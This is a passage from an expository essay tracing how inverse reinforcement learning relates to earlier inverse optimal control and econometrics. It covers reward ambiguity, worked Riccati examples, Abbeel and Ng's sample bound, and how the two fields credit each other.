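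Researchers can also test an inference method on simulated people whose costs are known. *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking* (2021) does this with a simulated walker that has five body segments. Some of the simulated people should violate the fitted model's assumptions, as they did when Schultheis and colleagues fitted a model without signal-dependent noise, because otherwise the test shows only that the software works.

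### Whether behaviour is enough

Critics can answer, as Armstrong and Mindermann do, that a person's response to a new task is just more behaviour, which a strange enough way of planning will also explain. For example, if the lighting in the car park improves and the driver still stops 20 cm short, he may be wrong about the length of the car, or he may have become more cautious in bright light.

Experimenters do not have to infer the agent model from the same behaviour as the cost. They can run a separate test to measure how precisely someone sees a target or senses the position of her hand, and treat the result as known. They can also reject an explanation that needs a new assumption for every task. Nobody can rule out that the driver becomes more cautious as the light increases, but anyone who proposes this theory should also be able to predict how he drives at dusk.

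This reply is convincing for arm movements, where physiology limits the plausible models and the tasks last less than a second. It is less convincing for choices about work, money or health. No separate test measures how far ahead someone plans a career. The errors that matter in these choices are also mistaken beliefs and lapses of will, which a model of noisy muscles and senses doesn't include.

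The distinction matters most to someone who wants to help the driver. A parking assistant that moves the car forward by 20 cm helps the mistaken driver but frightens the cautious one. More recordings of him parking in the same light would not show which kind he is. Telling him the car's true length would, if he believes it, because the mistaken driver would then stop at the line and the cautious one would stop where he did before.

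## What machine learning cited, found again or left aside

Potential shaping repeats Casti's operation on costs, and the anchor action repeats the economists' reference payoff. References can show which older results machine learning researchers knew, but a missing reference is very weak evidence that they didn't know a result, because conference papers are short. In 2004, for example, Abbeel and Ng had to put the longer versions of their proofs in a separate document for lack of space.

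### What the early papers name

Russell's 1998 abstract, which proposed inverse reinforcement learning, cites 23 works, but none by Kalman or by Bellman and Kalaba. It does cite a control paper from 1965, Åström's on Markov processes whose state the controller cannot fully observe, but that paper concerns the forward problem. Two of the works are by economists who study decisions made over time: Sargent's 1978 paper on how firms' demand for labour changes, and Rust's paper on whether people behave according to Bellman's principle of optimality. The list also includes Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book on decisions with several objectives, and studies of foraging bees and of the energy that horses use in different gaits.

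In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell took one starting point from economics. The abstract of their paper on shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, attributes to utility theory the fact that rescaling a reward preserves the best policy, and presents adding a potential term as another change that preserves it.

Abbeel and Ng cite 14 works. For economics, they refer readers to Ng and Russell's 2000 paper. They note that simple hand-made objectives often explain complicated movement, citing Hogan's work on jerk and Uno's on joint torque, two of the cost functions that Berret and colleagues later combined. They compare their margin between policies to Vapnik's support vector machines, which separate two classes of data by the widest possible gap. Ratliff and colleagues list "structured classification" as a keyword of their 2006 paper. The margin therefore seems to have come from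 statistical classification, although operations researchers later reached the same programme by looking for the centre of a cone.

Abbeel and Ng cite one result from operations research, Manne's 1960 linear programme for Markov decision processes, whose flow constraints produce potential shaping. They suggest that it could lead to another apprenticeship algorithm, because an engineer could directly limit how often the learner visits a state. They use none of the inverse results built on linear programming and do not cite Ahuja and Orlin's article, published three years earlier.

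### Kalman's question without the later answers

Later machine learning texts do mention Kalman. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) credits him with asking and answering the inverse question for a plant with one control, and credits a 1994 book by Boyd and colleagues with a simple convex formulation for several controls. Bagnell helped build the newer methods himself, working with Ratliff on maximum margin planning.

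The convexity is easy to see. When K is known, the formula for the optimal gain becomes BᵀP = RK, and the Riccati equation becomes

AᵀP + PA − KᵀRK + Q = 0.

Both equations are linear in the unknowns P, Q and R. Requiring Q to reward no deviation and R to penalise every control adds only convex constraints, so a solver can find a cost that fits or show that none exists. For the plant dx/dt = −x + u, where A = −1 and B = 1, a gain of K = 2 gives P = 2R and Q = 2P + 4R = 8R. This agrees with both earlier answers, Q = 8 with R = 1 and Q = 40 with R = 5. Setting P, Q and R all to zero also satisfies the equations, and only the condition on R excludes it.

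Course slides from McGill University (2024) give the same history as Bagnell: Kalman in 1964, Boyd in 1994, then Ng and Russell in 2000. Adams and colleagues move from Kalman straight to control papers from 1998 and 1999. All three histories leave out the period when Suga, Kreindler, Willems and Casti worked out which cost functions are equivalent.

Machine learning researchers get the credit for noticing the ambiguity instead. The McGill slides credit Ng and Russell, and Arora and Doshi say the two "first noticed" that many rewards, including zero, explain the same observations. Cao and colleagues credit Russell's 1998 abstract. Bagnell, who knows the control history, cites Abbeel and Ng for the point that infinitely many rewards lead to the same behaviour. Arora and Doshi's claim is reasonable for Markov decision processes, but Suga had published the same observation about regulators 33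 years before Ng and Russell.

The table below compares the two fields result by result. Either field may have had a result earlier than the date given.

| Result | Older fields | Inverse reinforcement learning | Whom machine learning papers credit | What inverse reinforcement learning added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many objectives give the same behaviour | Suga, 1967; Casti, 1974 | Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999 | Skalse and colleagues credit the 1999 paper | Proof that no other added term is safe for all dynamics |
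| Some objective fits any behaviour | Obermayer and Muckler, 1965; Kreindler and Jameson, 1972 | Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018 | Russell lists Rust on Bellman's principle | The case in which the planner is unknown too |
| The zero objective fits everything | Keshavarz and colleagues, 2011 | Ng and Russell, 2000 | Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell | Margins and bounds to exclude it |
| A convention selects one objective | R = 1, by 1965; reference payoff, 2002 | Bound on the reward, 2000; anchor action, 2020 | Abbeel and Ng compare their margin to Vapnik's | Distances between rewards that ignore the convention |
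| Estimation from noisy behaviour | Rust, 1987; Aswani and colleagues, 2015 | Abbeel and Ng, 2004; Ziebart and colleagues, 2008 | Bagnell links Ziebart's model to Rust | Bounds on the demonstrations needed to copy a policy |
| Several different problems as data | Keshavarz and colleagues, 2011 | Russell, 1998; Amin and colleagues, 2017 | Skalse and colleagues credit Amin and colleagues and Cao and colleagues | Tasks that the observer chooses, and exact conditions for noisy agents |

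The older fields are not ahead on every problem. Setting R = 1 excluded the zero objective, so control theorists had little reason to discuss it. Russell asked from the start for observations of behaviour in varied circumstances.

### What inverse reinforcement learning added

Bagnell lists five advances over the work of Kalman and Boyd. The newer methods apply, in principle, to any Markov decision process. They need only examples of behaviour, not a formula for the controller. They come with guarantees about how many examples are enough, and they tolerate imperfect behaviour. Some need only a routine that solves the forward problem, which they call a modest number of times.

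The guarantee that Abbeel and Ng proved has no counterpart in Kalman's work, because it concerns the copied behaviour and leaves the objective unknown. Suppose there are k features, the discount factor is γ, and the learner's total reward may fall short of the expert's by at most ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to record

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

runs by the expert. The number does not depend on how many states there are. For the hall and kitchen, with γ = 0.9, a shortfall of 1 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 1,750 runs. One run would actually do, since the agent always does the same thing, so the bound is most useful for showing how the requirement grows. If the true reward is not quite a weighted sum of the features, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error in that sum.

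Abbeel and Ng (2004) tested their method on a grid of 16,384 cells, where 30% of moves went in a random direction, with one feature for each of 64 regions. The learner needed only a few recorded runs of the expert to perform nearly as well, far fewer than methods that copied the expert's actions directly. The test gave their method an advantage because the true reward was a weighted sum of exactly the features the learner had.

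Abbeel and Ng's second test was a simulated motorway. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm then learned to drive the same way. Two of the styles produced collisions at the same rate, 0.06 on the paper's discounted measure. In one, the driver left the road and came back to hit cars in the right lane. In the other, he stayed in the middle lane and ignored everyone. The learned weight on collisions was 0.108 for the first and 0.009 for the second, so the method separated a driver who wanted to hit cars from one who didn't care. It did less well with a careful style that was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left, where the learned weights were 0.0078 for the middle and 0.0077 for the left. Abbeel and Ng say that the weights generally make sense but that their theory guarantees nothing about them. They also chose the final policy by looking at the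 candidates, and could not score it because nobody had written down a true reward.

Another addition was to learn the form of the cost as well as its weights. Bagnell describes how his group did this for Crusher, an off-road robot that drove thousands of kilometres. Its planner looked for the cheapest route over a map of costs, and the code that turned sensor readings into costs had taken more engineering effort than any other part. Their algorithm, LEARCH (for "learning to search"), starts with the same cost everywhere, so the planned route is a straight line. It then compares this route with the one a human driver took. Terrain that only the planner crossed becomes an example where the cost should rise, and terrain that only the driver crossed becomes an example where it should fall. An ordinary learning method, such as a neural network, is trained to predict these corrections from the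 sensor features. The algorithm adds the prediction to the logarithm of the cost, plans again, and repeats. The cost can therefore be a complicated function of the features, and because it is an exponential, it can never be zero.

Most of these methods still required a known model of how the system would respond to each action. The 2016 paper *Guided Cost Learning* removed that requirement for high-dimensional robots controlled through joint torques.

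Allowing for imperfect behaviour was new to control theory but not to economics. In Rust's 1987 model, a bus manager responds to shocks that the economist cannot see, and Bagnell points out that the causal-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues has the same interpretation. Researchers have nonetheless kept announcing the connection between economics and machine learning. Sanghvi and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, report "previously unknown connections" between the methods of the two fields. O'Briant (2024), in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, links Rust's estimation algorithm to the linear programme of Ng and Russell and to the projection method of Abbeel and Ng. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL Part II*, still finds it remarkable that two communities are working on the same inverse problem.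 Sanghvi and colleagues may well have been first to connect those particular algorithms, but Russell had already made the general link in 1998 by citing work from economics.

Adams and colleagues describe 2013 experiments in which Piot, Geist and Pietquin compared recovering a reward with copying the policy directly. When the reward was complicated and the environment stayed the same, estimating the reward only added error. Recovering the reward worked better when the reward was simple or the dynamics changed. The same researchers later found that it could also work better with complicated rewards, given a good representation of the reward and the transitions.

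### Two names and several boundaries

Researchers disagree about how inverse optimal control differs from inverse reinforcement learning, and some of their definitions are close to opposites.

| Source | Inverse optimal control | Inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and Doshi | Learns a map from states to actions, and need not recover the reward | Recovers the reward |
| *Inverse optimal control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* | Recovers the cost, in the method proposed there | Many algorithms recover only the control law |
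| Bagnell | The plant is known | The name suggests an unknown plant, so it is misleading |
| Adams and colleagues | Began with a state-space model and a concern for stability | Uses a Markov decision process and demonstrations |
| *Guided Cost Learning* | The same problem | The same problem |

What to call Abbeel and Ng's algorithm depends on the definition used. It takes everything about the Markov decision process as given except the reward, so Bagnell would call it inverse optimal control. It aims only to produce a policy, so Adams and colleagues would call its goal apprenticeship learning, with inverse reinforcement learning as one step toward it. *Guided Cost Learning* has "inverse optimal control" in its title, but its method works without a known plant, which is the only case Bagnell would call inverse reinforcement learning.

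The second row of the table comes from a 2010 paper about agents that are penalized for every change they make to the way the world would move if left alone. Like the noisy agent's entropy bonus, this penalty is a curved term, and it makes the cost recoverable. The paper applies the control theorists' name, inverse optimal control, to a Markov decision process. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) does the same, with a method that requires only that no small change would improve the demonstration.

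Adams and colleagues also date the merger to 2012, but for a different reason. The earlier control work they mean starts from a function V(x) that some control can always decrease, which guarantees stability. The designer treats V as if it were the lowest total cost, derives the control from it, and then finds the cost that this control minimises. This avoids solving the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. For the plant dx/dt = x + u, choosing V = 3x² and a control penalty of u² gives the gain 3 and the cost 3x² + u². This method uses no observed behaviour, but in 2012 Aghasadeghi and colleagues used recorded trajectories in place of the control law.

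That describes the methods fairly but is misleading about the older results, since Kalman and Casti did not choose a stability function in advance. Neither survey's description of inverse optimal control would lead a reader to expect the field to include a theory of equivalent objectives.

### Borrowing in the other direction

Control theorists have also borrowed from machine learning and operations research. *Inverse Optimal Control for Deterministic Continuous time Nonlinear Systems* lists Abbeel and Ng's algorithm as one of three existing methods for its problem, and bases its own method on inverse optimization. Like those methods, it writes the cost as a weighted sum of known functions. Kalman did not need this form because his costs were all quadratic.

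Some control theorists have also adopted the name "inverse reinforcement learning." The 2026 paper *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* assumes far less than Kalman did, since neither the plant nor the expert's gain is known, but it still counts finding an equivalent cost as success. For example, if the expert has Q = 8 and R = 1 and a researcher picks R = 5, then Q = 40 is a correct result.

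This standard is sensible for someone who wants a controller for the same plant, but wrong for someone who will change the plant, as in the example of the driver in the boat. The method's name may also lead readers to expect it to recover the expert's own objective.

Researchers could report the other costs that fit even without a model. Casti's operation can be carried out without the matrices A and B, because recorded runs contain the same information if the control varies enough. They can compute any quadratic function of the state along the runs. If its rate of change depends only on the state and not on the control, adding that rate to the cost leaves the best control unchanged. For the vehicle, the square of the position meets this condition, but the square of the speed does not.
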